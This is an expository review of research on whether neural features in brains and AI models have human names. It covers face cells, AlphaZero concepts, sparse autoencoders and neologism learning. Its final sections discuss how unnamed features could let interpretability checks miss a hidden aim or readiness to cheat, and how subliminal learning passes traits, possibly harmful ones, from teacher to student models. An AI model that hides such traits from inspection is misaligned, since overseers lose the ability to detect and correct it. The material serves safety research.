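These weights came from responses averaged from 50 to 220 milliseconds after an image appeared. Shi and colleagues also divided this period into 20-millisecond windows. Until about 100 milliseconds, the weights for faces resembled the weights for objects, and both favoured the general features that distinguish faces from other things. The weights for faces then changed across the population in less than 20 milliseconds, while those for objects stayed the same. Tuning for the main general features clearly reversed in 62% of ML cells and 57% of AM cells, and the change happened later in AM.

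To illustrate a reversal with invented numbers, suppose face A scores 4 for roundness and 2 for the distance between the eyes, while face B scores 3 for both. At first, the cell's weights are 2 for roundness and 0 for eye distance, so its response is 8 to face A and 6 to face B. After the switch, the weights are −1 and 3, so its response is 2 to face A and 6 to face B. Roundness now reduces the response, and eye distance, which had no effect before, increases it.

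After the switch, real cells also became sensitive to new facial details, such as chin shape. When Shi and colleagues used enough cells to reconstruct the faces the monkeys had seen, the later responses were better than the early ones for telling individuals apart. A decoder trained on the early responses failed on the later ones, and vice versa.

A strong response was not enough to cause the switch. Animal bodies without visible faces excited the cells more than some faces did, but did not trigger the switch. Some degraded images of faces triggered it even though the cells responded fairly weakly to them.

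These findings give the old name considerable support. After about 100 milliseconds, the cells process faces differently from objects, which is hard to describe without the word "face". But the findings also support the critics' account, in which the early response uses general features. In The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026), Shahab Bakhtiari, a psychologist not involved in the study, suggested that the two theories described the same thing at different times.

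Neither theory had described cells that switch from one code to the other. Some researchers had proposed that the brain detects a face before examining its details, but not that the same cells do both by changing their tuning. Labels such as "face cell" and "roundness cell" made the switch easy to miss because they imply that a cell always responds to the same thing. Averaging a cell's response over time also hides any change. A better word for the stimulus a cell responds to most would not have solved this problem.

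The best way to describe the switch is still uncertain. Shi and colleagues interpret it as a shift from detecting a face to telling faces apart. Johannes Fahrenfort, another outside scientist, told The Transmitter that it could instead reflect a change in perceptual organisation or conscious experience. Shi and colleagues also found weaker and less consistent switches outside the face patches, where cells changed their tuning for the stimuli they responded to most. The switch may therefore be a general process that is especially clear for faces.

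The experiment also provides a new way to check the name. Shi and colleagues calculated a score for each image from changes in which cells responded most strongly, without needing people to sort the images into faces and objects first. The score showed a clear switch for human and monkey faces, mixed results for dog faces and weaker effects for illusory faces. Researchers could score images evolved with XDream, which human viewers say are not faces, to test whether a monkey's face patches process them like real faces.

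### Cells that respond to particular people

Some cells in the human brain have even more specific names. In the amygdala and hippocampus, two regions involved in memory, researchers have recorded cells that respond to many different pictures of the same person. Other cells respond to several people. A common explanation is that the patient associates these people with each other, as they might Bill and Hillary Clinton.

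In *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons* (2025), Cao, Wang and colleagues also looked for a visual explanation. Their four experiments covered 3,581 neurons in 19 neurosurgical patients. In the main experiment, patients saw 500 photographs of 50 celebrities while the researchers recorded from cells in both regions. Of the 1,577 cells active enough to analyse, 155 responded selectively to particular people, 53 to one person and 102 to several.

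The researchers used a face-recognition network to arrange the photographs on a map, with similar-looking faces close together. For 42 of the 102 cells, all the people the cell responded to fell within a single region. Faces in that region shared a combination of features, such as skin tone, eye shape and lip thickness. English has words for each feature but usually not for the combination, so these cells are good candidates for responding to unfamiliar features.

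A researcher who considered only the relationships between celebrities could easily have misnamed these cells. Patients tended to rate celebrities who looked alike as more closely related (the two ratings had an average correlation of 0.40), so a cell that responded to a certain kind of face could seem to represent a concept linking those celebrities.

But the older explanation is still right for some cells. Cao and colleagues classified 62 of the cells that responded to several people by whether appearance or relationships could explain their responses. Appearance alone explained 16, relationships alone explained 6, both explained 21, and neither explained the remaining 19. Some of those 19 may have a function that nobody has thought of. Others may not be selective, since about 79 of the 1,577 cells would pass the first statistical test by chance even if none distinguished between people.

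Cells that followed appearance also responded earlier, at about 264 milliseconds, compared with 387 for cells that followed relationships and 438 for cells that responded to only one person. This fits the idea that the brain uses visual features to build a representation of a person.

*A neuronal code for object representation and memory* (Cao, Brunner and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to objects. Of 874 cells, 121 responded selectively to at least one of 50 categories, and 82 of these responded to more than one. For 45 of the 82, the categories lay together on a map of visual features. One cell that responded to chairs also responded to an image labelled "apple", which showed an indoor scene containing pictures of apples and looked much more like the chair images than like other apple images. This suggests that the cell responded to visual features, though "apple" was also an odd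 label for the picture. An analysis based on the image labels would have treated the response as an exception.

### A food response that nobody was looking for

In brain imaging, researchers can avoid choosing categories in advance by searching for patterns in the responses and then naming them. Khosla, Ratan Murty and Kanwisher (2022) did this in *A Highly Selective Response to Food in Human Visual Cortex*, using functional MRI, which measures brain activity in small cubes of tissue called voxels. Researchers had already found areas that responded selectively to faces, places, bodies and words, mostly by looking for them. Kanwisher told MIT that there could be others that "we might not think to look for".

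A response can go unnoticed partly because voxels are large. Each voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, according to the US science agency NSF, so a large population can mask the response of a smaller one. Suppose one population responds at a level of 10 to food and 0 to faces, and another does the reverse. A voxel with 20% of its neurons in the first population and 80% in the second would respond at a level of 2 to food and 8 to faces. A researcher who looked only at this voxel would call it face-selective and miss the food response.

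Khosla and colleagues separated such mixtures with a method called non-negative matrix factorisation. It approximates the response of voxel *v* to image *i* as

response ≈ Σₖ Rᵢₖ Wₖᵥ

where Rᵢₖ is how strongly component *k* responds to the image and Wₖᵥ is how much that component contributes to the voxel. The method searches for values of R and W, none of them negative, that best reproduce the data. Because the mixture varies between voxels, it can sometimes recover populations that no single voxel reveals. It uses no category names.

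The data came from a large collection of brain responses to photographs of natural scenes. *Reassessing the Food Selective Component in Human Visual Cortex* (Fang, Khosla and Kanwisher, 2024) reports that the 2022 analysis found a component that was consistent across participants and strongly correlated with how prominent food was in each image. Two other teams reported similar food responses, all in two bands of the visual cortex. All three teams used the same dataset, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate experiments would have been.

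One of those teams also ran a separate brain-imaging experiment with greyscale pictures, described in *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex*. The experiment confirmed the response to food, so colour cannot be the whole explanation.

This discovery changed the known map of the visual cortex, but the category it added already had a very common name, "food", and researchers could have tested for it at any time. The earlier gap shows how much researchers can miss when they choose categories in advance, even if every missing category has an ordinary name.

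People also influenced the method's results. Their choice of photographs limited the patterns it could find, and they had to interpret the components. Khosla and colleagues chose a familiar name because it matched the images well, much as earlier researchers had done with face cells. The component could respond to food, as the name suggests, or to visual features that foods often share. Researchers could investigate this by generating images that the component responds to strongly and asking people whether they see anything edible.

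## Finding concepts that people had no word for

The food response had an ordinary name that nobody had thought to test. A pattern with no name is harder to find, because researchers need some other sign that it is real. They might check whether someone can learn it from examples, or whether changing it affects a network's output in a predictable way. Chess is a good place to look for such patterns, since players have spent centuries naming their ideas and programs now play far better than any human.

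### Known ideas in a chess program

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) examined how much human chess knowledge the network had acquired on its own.

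The researchers used concepts that someone had already written as computer functions, such as whether a player still has both bishops. Some came from the chess engine Stockfish, which has separate scores for concepts such as king safety and mobility, and the researchers wrote another 116 themselves. For each concept, they trained a linear probe to predict the function's value from the activations in one layer of AlphaZero, using up to 100,000 positions from human games. They repeated this for every layer and many stages of training.

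The probes predicted many of the concepts well once AlphaZero had trained for long enough. The researchers also fitted a simple model to predict the network's evaluation of a position from the difference in piece counts alone, and it gave each piece a value close to the one in chess textbooks. A network can therefore learn some human categories without any human examples, which is a reason to expect familiar labels to fit some of its features.

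For most concepts, though, the probes stopped improving about halfway through the network. McGrath and colleagues concluded that their concepts covered only the earlier layers. They also broke the activations into components with non-negative matrix factorisation, the method used in the food discovery, and could not explain most of the components in the later layers. Like a fixed list of labels, a probe is limited to concepts that someone has already defined.

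### From preferred moves to a vector

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in the same program without defining them first. They began with positions where one version of AlphaZero and a somewhat stronger version disagreed about the best move. They reasoned that ideas AlphaZero learned late in training would tend to be complex.

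For each position, AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that it prefers and other lines that it rejects. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains the preference and that it corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. They looked for a vector **v** that satisfies

**v** · **z**⁺ₜ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻ₜ for every move *t*

where **z**⁺ₜ is the activation after *t* moves of the preferred line and **z**⁻ₜ is the activation at the same point in a rejected line. If the preferred line seemed to *avoid* something, they reversed the inequality. Among the vectors that qualify, they chose the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which tends to leave most entries at zero. (A vector made up entirely of zeros also satisfies the condition as printed, so the actual calculation must include some further requirement, such as a minimum gap.)

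Suppose a layer has only two numbers. The preferred line produces (3, 1) and then (5, 2), while a rejected line produces (1, 4) and then (2, 2). The vector (1, 0) satisfies the condition, because 3 is more than 1 and 5 is more than 2. The vector (0, 1) fails at the first move, because 1 is less than 4. A real layer has up to 16,384 numbers, so many vectors would fit one pair of lines. The researchers narrowed the choice by adding rejected lines that branched off at different moves.

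### Filters for teachability and novelty

Many of the resulting vectors applied to only one position or represented something players already knew. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues collected other positions in which the same inequalities held, which they called prototypes. They then tested whether the prototypes could teach the concept to a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of test positions. They trained the student on some prototypes and tested it on the rest.

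Students trained on a concept's prototypes learned it much faster than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student played these positions as well as AlphaZero did after another 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training.

This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues report that figure alongside their rule for choosing a student, but do not say how many candidates failed because the student could not learn them.

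The second filter was for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games through the network, and the same number from AlphaZero's own games. From each set of activations they extracted a list of basic directions, then rebuilt the concept's vector as closely as they could from the first *k* directions on each list:

novelty = squared error with human directions − squared error with AlphaZero's directions

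Suppose the vector is (3, 4), the human directions can reproduce only the first number, and AlphaZero's can reproduce only the second. The error is 4² = 16 with the human directions and 3² = 9 with AlphaZero's, so the novelty is 16 − 9 = 7. The researchers kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave a smaller error than the human ones at every value of *k* they tried. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 175 of every 10,000 candidates would pass both filters.

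A concept can pass the novelty filter even if some players know it. Grandmasters might understand a plan but rarely get to play it because their opponents avoid it. The margin could also be small, since the human positions covered nearly as many independent directions as AlphaZero's in the layer the researchers relied on most (7,857 compared with 8,269).

The teachability filter discards any concept that a weaker network cannot pick up from examples, even if AlphaZero relies on it. The study can therefore show that some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts are learnable, but not what share of them are. The filter could also pass concepts that people can't learn, since the weaker network has the same design as AlphaZero.

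### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried the surviving concepts on four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles. The study's 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's lines in the same positions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. They never saw a label or a description of a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

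| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because whole-puzzle changes with this average and breakdown would give a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is therefore much less certain than the reported error implies, though it is probably still more than chance.

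A bigger weakness is that the study had no comparison group of grandmasters. Some of them could have studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, as some of the student networks did. As it is, the grandmasters' gain could have come from learning to expect strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that players at this level already look for non-obvious moves. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

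One of the concepts shows how hard such an idea can be to put into words. In the first puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural way to bring it into play. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where Black can drive it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn move has weakened Black's king position. In one continuation, this lets White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. In another puzzle from the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares White to sacrifice a pawn in front of White's own king. The grandmaster called the pawn move "not natural". After studying the concept, the grandmaster solved two of four puzzles, up from none of four.

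Schut and colleagues describe the concept as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, often while improving the placement of White's pieces. That description would fit many good chess moves, and they admit that it may not be clear exactly what the puzzles have in common. Each move is easy to explain, but it is hard to state a general rule for when to play like this.

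This is consistent with an unfamiliar feature, but also with a vector that combined several familiar ideas, or a set of puzzles that had little in common except difficulty. We could be more confident that there was a single idea to learn if grandmasters who studied one concept improved more on that concept's puzzles than on others.

### "Unknown" concepts in headlines and speeches

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also work without a list of concepts. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that SAEs are most useful when researchers don't know what they are looking for. In earlier comparisons where researchers already knew which concept they wanted, SAEs did no better than simpler methods, and often worse. For example, asking a language model in the prompt to write about the Golden Gate Bridge works better than turning up an SAE feature.

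Researchers studied why some news headlines attract more readers. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of headlines and picked out the features that predicted engagement. A language model labelled these features, and the researchers then tested whether headlines that fit each label got more engagement. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives they tried, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful.

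Peng and colleagues, however, call a concept "unknown" if a researcher could not have specified it beforehand as the answer to a particular question. They say the concept itself may be very familiar, such as "surprise". Their list of features from headlines and speeches in the US Congress includes direct demands, cats and postal reform. These successes are new uses for existing words, much like the discovery of the food response, and provide little evidence about concepts that have no name.

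The procedure would also have trouble finding such a concept because its last step tests the label instead of the feature's activations. A feature whose activations predict engagement very well might fail this test because its label was poor. Researchers could look for unfamiliar features by investigating those whose activations predict engagement much better than their labels do. Some of those labels would just be careless, but the search would not start by discarding the features that are hardest to name.

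### Protein features with no database entry

Biology may be a better place to find unnamed concepts because its catalogues are known to be incomplete. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and biologists look for motifs, which are short patterns that recur in protein regions with the same function. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that a leading database of these motifs had only about 350 entries in 2025.

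In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on a small version of ESM-2, a language model that reads amino acids instead of words. They trained a dictionary of 10,240 features for each of its six layers and compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of protein annotations reviewed by experts. In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a concept, but across the layers more than 80% of features had no match.

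A match could also be misleading. Three features had the same label, for a barrel-shaped structure in one family of bacterial proteins. One responded almost exclusively to that family's barrels, but the other two responded to protein barrels more generally, so the label was too narrow for them.

Simon and Zou asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe a sample of 1,200 features. For each feature, they gave Claude database information about a few dozen proteins, along with how strongly each protein activated the feature. Claude wrote a description, then used it to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the feature. The median correlation between the predicted and actual values was 0.72. The accuracy of these predictions was only weakly correlated (0.11) with how closely the feature matched a database concept.

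The lack of a database entry is a poor guide to whether a feature has a name. One feature responded to the hexapeptide beta helix, a fold that biologists had already named but that Swiss-Prot does not annotate. Another was active on a protein that lacked the label "Nudix box" because of a missing annotation; the motif is listed for that protein in a second database.

These results may still overstate how nameable the features are. The sample left out features that few proteins activate strongly. Claude could also draw on the terms in the database text, and it had to predict only the peak activation for a whole protein. A description of a protein family might be enough to predict that, even if it doesn't identify what in the protein the feature responds to.

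Simon and Zou also tested three other features, which are active on glycine, an amino acid, where it recurs at every third position in a chain. When they turned these features up at a single glycine, the model became more likely to predict another glycine three places further on. When they turned up features that respond to glycine in general, the prediction changed only at that same position. The repeating pattern is easy to describe, but the test would have worked just as well if nobody had a word for it.

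Researchers have also started to treat unexplained protein features as leads. Some features predict a protein's properties but have no known function. Adams and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, hypothesise that some of these play a part in unknown mechanisms. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports previously uncharacterised amino acids that may help small antibody fragments withstand heat. It adds that interpreting a feature still depends heavily on experts reading the results by hand. If experiments confirm some of these leads, biologists will presumably name what they find, as they have named motifs.

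### Addition by rotation

Some mechanisms have an exact description that most people would never think of. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Neel Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives a well-known example from a small network that had learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113.

A 12-hour clock works in a similar way, since seven hours after 8 o'clock is 3 o'clock. You can calculate this with angles. Each hour is 30°, so 8 is 240° and 7 is 210°. Together they make 450°, which is one full turn plus 90°, and 90° is 3 o'clock.

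The network had learned a version of this with 113 positions. It represented a number *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* is a fixed angle, and combined two numbers using a rule from trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

There is a matching rule for the sine. The network then gave each possible answer *c* a score based on cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is correct. If *w* were one step around the circle, or about 3.2°, the correct answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, which is too close to be reliable. The network therefore added up the scores from several rotations with different step sizes, because only the correct answer scores 1 on all of them.

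Nanda and colleagues found this by applying a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves, to the network's weights and activations. To check the explanation, they removed the waves it relies on, and the network could no longer do the task. Removing the other waves did not hurt its performance.

A labeler who saw only the inputs that most activated one of this network's neurons would see pairs of numbers with no obvious connection. The explanation uses existing words, such as "cosine", but only someone who knows the mathematics could have written it, so whether a feature is unfamiliar depends partly on the labeler. It probably also helped that people had already worked out the trigonometry. A network that relied on mathematics nobody had developed yet would be much harder to explain.

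Other networks do sums in ways that are easier to describe. Peng and colleagues recount how researchers traced a language model's answer to 36 + 59. One feature stood for a final digit of 5 and another for adding a number near 40 to a number near 50, and together they gave 95.

### Teaching a model a new word

If no existing word fits a concept, researchers can coin one. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested a way to do this with language models. A model represents each token it reads as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers added one new word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, and initially gave it the embedding of an unrelated word. They then trained only this embedding.

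The training examples were questions followed by a request such as "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap. Each came with a response that had the desired property, such as being one sentence long, and an ordinary response for contrast. Training adjusted the word's embedding to make the desired response more likely, and none of the examples defined the word.

Hewitt and colleagues then asked the model what the new word meant. In one version, the model listed synonyms. In another, it answered 12 open questions about the word, and a second model condensed the replies into a single instruction. To test whether these descriptions were accurate and not just plausible, the researchers replaced the new word in the request with each description and checked whether the model behaved the same way.

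They scored each request by how much of the gap it closed between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples:

gap closed = (score − usual score) / (training score − usual score)

| Property | New word | Model's description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
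| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The model's descriptions generally worked almost as well as the new words. It described wrong answers as "like a digital shrug", although it had seen only examples of them.

All of these properties already had good English descriptions, which let the researchers create the examples. Five more, such as content about islands or payments, came from an existing set of test concepts and were also easy to describe. The experiment therefore shows that a new word can carry a meaning the researchers already had in mind, but it doesn't yet show that a new word can capture a meaning they hadn't thought of.

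The researchers also trained a word for responses to which a stronger model, Gemini, assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference response. This comes closer to a concept that people had no word for, because the researchers could define the property exactly but it isn't obvious what such responses look like. The model produced them 67% of the time when its prompt used the new word, compared with 28% when its prompt contained five examples instead. The same approach might work for unfamiliar SAE features. Researchers could choose training responses by how strongly they activate a feature, without describing the feature first, and then ask the model what the new word means.

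### A "lack" answer

In an earlier trial, Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word for one-sentence answers and asked Gemma for synonyms. Oddly, one of its suggestions, "lack", shortened responses. When they asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, closing 65% of the gap in length to the training examples. Asked for a tiramisu recipe this way, Gemma named three ingredients and added "Repeat." The word also shortened the median response of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4.

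Hewitt and colleagues use the term "machine-only synonyms" for words that seem unrelated to people but have a similar effect on models. "Lack" may not fully fit this definition, since a person could guess that "a lack answer" is one with something missing. Any odd request might also shorten answers, whatever the word. But "record", which the model suggested for the same property in a later test, had no effect, so the choice of word matters. Gemma and Gemini both come from Google, so it would be useful to test "lack" on models from other companies.

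The other synonyms suggest a different problem, because the model seems to have been partly describing the word each embedding started from. For short answers, its main suggestions were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical", and the embedding had started as a copy of "accurate". For frequent use of "like", it suggested "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", and the embedding had started from "single". The model also left "short" out of its main suggestions for short answers, a naming error that isn't due to a gap in English.

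Machine-only synonyms could also affect ordinary feature labels. If a labeler used a word in a sense that the model judging the label shares but people don't, the label would get a high detection score and still mislead human readers. The mistake would be hard to notice because the word would look familiar. Testing some labels with human judges as well as models would help catch it.

### Are existing words enough?

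In their earlier position paper calling for new words, Hewitt and colleagues also answer the objection that existing words are enough. They agree that existing words may be able to describe any concept, but reply that the description might be long and awkward. If English had no word for "house", people could still describe one, but they would have to repeat the description every time, and they could not easily form words like "houseboat" and "courthouse". Similarly, chess players could discuss a game without words like "fork" and "pin", but it would take much longer.

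Another reason they give for new words is that familiar ones encourage false confidence. For example, OpenAI's "sentiment neuron" may not track what people mean by sentiment. They suggest writing "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", as a reminder that the machine's concept may differ from the human one in ways nobody has worked out. This would help prevent nearest-word errors, but readers would learn less from the name.

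The two sides disagree about whether long descriptions are good enough, but neither claims that some concepts are impossible to describe in English. Schut and colleagues say that a truly new concept may need a new term, since any description in existing words will make it sound like something familiar. Their chess study does not settle the question, because they taught their concepts with examples, without names or full descriptions, and so did not test whether a better description would have been enough. The experiments with Gemma give the objection some support, since existing words closed 83% of the gap on average when the model could use enough of them. But that is about what one would expect for properties such as flattery, which people could already describe.

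Coining a word for a concept also doesn't explain it, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge. People still have to learn the word from examples or from a definition, which may be the same long description that the word replaced. That effort is worthwhile for a concept that researchers discuss every week, but less so for most entries in a dictionary of millions of features. For those, a sentence or two of description and a good set of examples would usually be more useful than an unfamiliar name.

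## What unnamed features mean for checking AI systems for safety

Developers inspect the inside of a model partly to catch problems that its behaviour has not yet revealed, such as a hidden aim or a readiness to cheat. If labelers overlook some features, an inspection could miss the one that matters. For that to be dangerous, four conditions have to hold:

1. The model has a feature that no existing word or short phrase picks out.
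2. The feature affects behaviour that matters for safety.
3. Labelers miss it or give it a misleading name.
4. No other check catches the behaviour.

The share of features that meet all four conditions is a product, in which each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold:

P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has 10 million features, one in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and one in 1,000 of those affects safety. That gives ten unfamiliar features that affect safety. If labelers miss eight of them and other checks catch seven of those eight, one goes undetected. With millions of features, a real problem can go undetected even if that requires several unlikely conditions. The conditions may also occur together, since a feature that is rarely active is harder to label and less likely to show its effects in a test. Nobody knows the real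 rates, but there is some evidence about each condition.

### Whether AI systems will share our concepts

One reason to expect few unfamiliar features is that the structure of the world may make some concepts more useful than others to any mind. To predict how a gas will affect its surroundings, you need its temperature, pressure and volume, but not the position of every molecule. In *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposes that most systems have short summaries like this. Under the hypothesis, ordinary human concepts describe these summaries, and many kinds of mind will learn roughly the same ones.

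Readers of the post objected that even people, whose brains are very similar, develop different concepts. For example, traditional Polynesian navigators track a voyage using a reference island, which may be imaginary, and some anthropologists mistook it for an emergency refuge. Wentworth replied to a similar objection that a mind need not use every natural concept, so people on a tropical island may have no concept of snow. The natural abstraction hypothesis can therefore still hold, but it is less reassuring, because an AI system trained on more data than anyone could read might have learned a natural concept that has no human name.

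Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when one agent's concepts must translate into another's. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's variable must account for everything that links the two observations. For Alice's variable, Λ, this means that

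P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

Alice can be sure that Bob's variable determines hers, whatever variable Bob uses, if and only if each observation alone is also enough to work out Λ:

H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0

Temperature meets both conditions for two separate parts of a gas in equilibrium. You can find the temperature from either part, and once you know it, you can learn nothing more about one part from the other. The proof works because anything Alice can work out from either observation alone is shared by both, and Bob's variable has to contain everything they share.

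If Alice is an AI system and Bob is a person, the theorem gives conditions under which the system's concept must be translatable into the person's. But it assumes both make the same predictions about the observations, and unfamiliar features seem most likely where a system predicts better than people do. A translatable concept may also have no name. People could have calculated body mass index from height and weight long before there was a term for it.

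The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is a claim about networks in particular. It holds that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text. A common way to test this is to compare which items each network treats as similar:

overlap = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |N_X(*i*) ∩ N_Y(*i*)| / *k*

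where N_X(*i*) and N_Y(*i*) are the *k* items closest to item *i* in the two networks, and *n* is the number of items. If two networks typically agree on three of an item's ten closest neighbours, the overlap is 0.3. With 1,001 items, two unrelated networks would average 10/1,000, or 0.01.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some other popular measures are less reliable. Measures that compare all the items at once give higher scores to networks with longer lists of activations, even if the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to report the best match between any two layers, which favours deeper networks because they have more pairs of layers. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by counting only the similarity beyond what they found after shuffling the items. Most of the apparent global convergence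 disappeared. Items still had similar neighbours across networks, but the distances between items were not similar.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replies that this comparison changed two things at once. The local measure recorded which items were related, while the global ones depended on numerical distances or similarities. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, it finds the shortest set of links that joins all the items, then counts how many links the networks share. This agreement also survived the correction and generally grew with model size, but it weakened when the lengths of the links had to match as well.

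Both teams find that networks are more alike in which things they group together than in how closely they group them. This makes it plausible that familiar words will fit many features at least roughly, but it does not show that they fit exactly. Neither test examines individual features.

The tests also compare networks with one another, not with people. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compares the properties that people and language models associate with abstract concepts. The models gave more verbal associations than people did and fewer properties related to emotions and internal states. Models from different companies resembled one another much more than they resembled people, and scale did not explain the gap, so networks could be converging on something other than human concepts. Shared training data may explain some of the convergence. But people wrote most of the text and took most of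 the photographs in that data, which is also a reason to expect considerable overlap with human categories.

### Reasons to expect a growing gap

Hewitt and colleagues answer the convergence argument in their position paper. They accept that the gap may have seemed to narrow while machines were catching up with people, but they expect it to widen as machines overtake us. Their example is a move that surprised top players, the 37th in the second game of the 2016 Go match between the program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. They suggest that the move may reflect a general concept that people don't yet understand.

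A surprising move is weak evidence that a program has learned an unfamiliar concept, because the program could also have found the move by using familiar ideas more accurately or looking further ahead. The chess experiment with four grandmasters is more informative, although it had no comparison group.

Image recognition provides an older and clearer case. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that people see no difference, but a network misclassifies it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) altered photographs so that a network would mistake, say, a dog for a cat, and then labelled the dog "cat". They built a training set this way, and it looked mislabelled to a person. A new network trained only on these images recognised unaltered photographs of cats far better than chance. The alterations must therefore have contained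 real information about how pictures of cats differ from other pictures.

Features that predict well but mean nothing to people show that a network can rely on patterns people overlook entirely. But people seem to miss these patterns as much because they can't see them as because they lack words for them. These features also provide little evidence about how common such patterns are in language models, whose training data is mostly words.

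### No word yet, or no possible description

A more radical version of the worry is that AI systems could have concepts that no human language could ever express. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued against a similar idea about languages in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974). He reasoned that to recognise that someone is speaking a language, we have to make sense of much of what they say, which means finding many beliefs that we share with them. We would have no good reason to think it was a language if we could translate none of it, and if we could translate most of it, we could use the shared part to explain the rest.

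The second half of this argument matches experience. Hewitt and colleagues say that many languages lack an equivalent of the Dutch word "gezelligheid", but they explain it in a few words as a sense of warmth, cosiness and sometimes friendship in company.

The first half applies less well to neural networks. Researchers can show that a feature exists by measuring its effects. They don't have to translate it, as they would a sentence that someone believes, so failing to understand it is no reason to doubt that it exists. They can also always describe a feature exactly by printing the numbers that define it, although nobody would learn much from them.

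Davidson's argument is still useful for separating features that have no word yet from features that cannot be expressed. The evidence from chess, proteins and small arithmetic networks concerns patterns that are hard to describe or that nobody has named, and none of it shows that they can't be described. The safety concern holds even if every feature can be described. A specialist might be able to describe a feature after a month of work, but an automated labeler that spends a few seconds on it can miss it. Features of this kind very probably exist, especially in systems that outperform people at a task, but there is no good estimate of how many.

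### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

It is harder to establish whether such features affect safety. The most striking result people might cite is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026. They studied distillation, in which developers train a student model on the output of a teacher model. They told a teacher that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. After removing anything that could refer to owls, they trained a student on the numbers, and the student became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. Tendencies towards harmful behaviour could pass from teacher to student in the same way.

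van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the basic effect and found that it varies a lot. One student model, Qwen2.5-7B, named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of its answers after learning from numbers written by a teacher with that preference. A student trained on ordinary numbers did so in 0.06%. But a model from the French company Mistral showed almost no effect for any trait, and Qwen became *less* likely to name some animals after training on numbers from teachers that preferred them.

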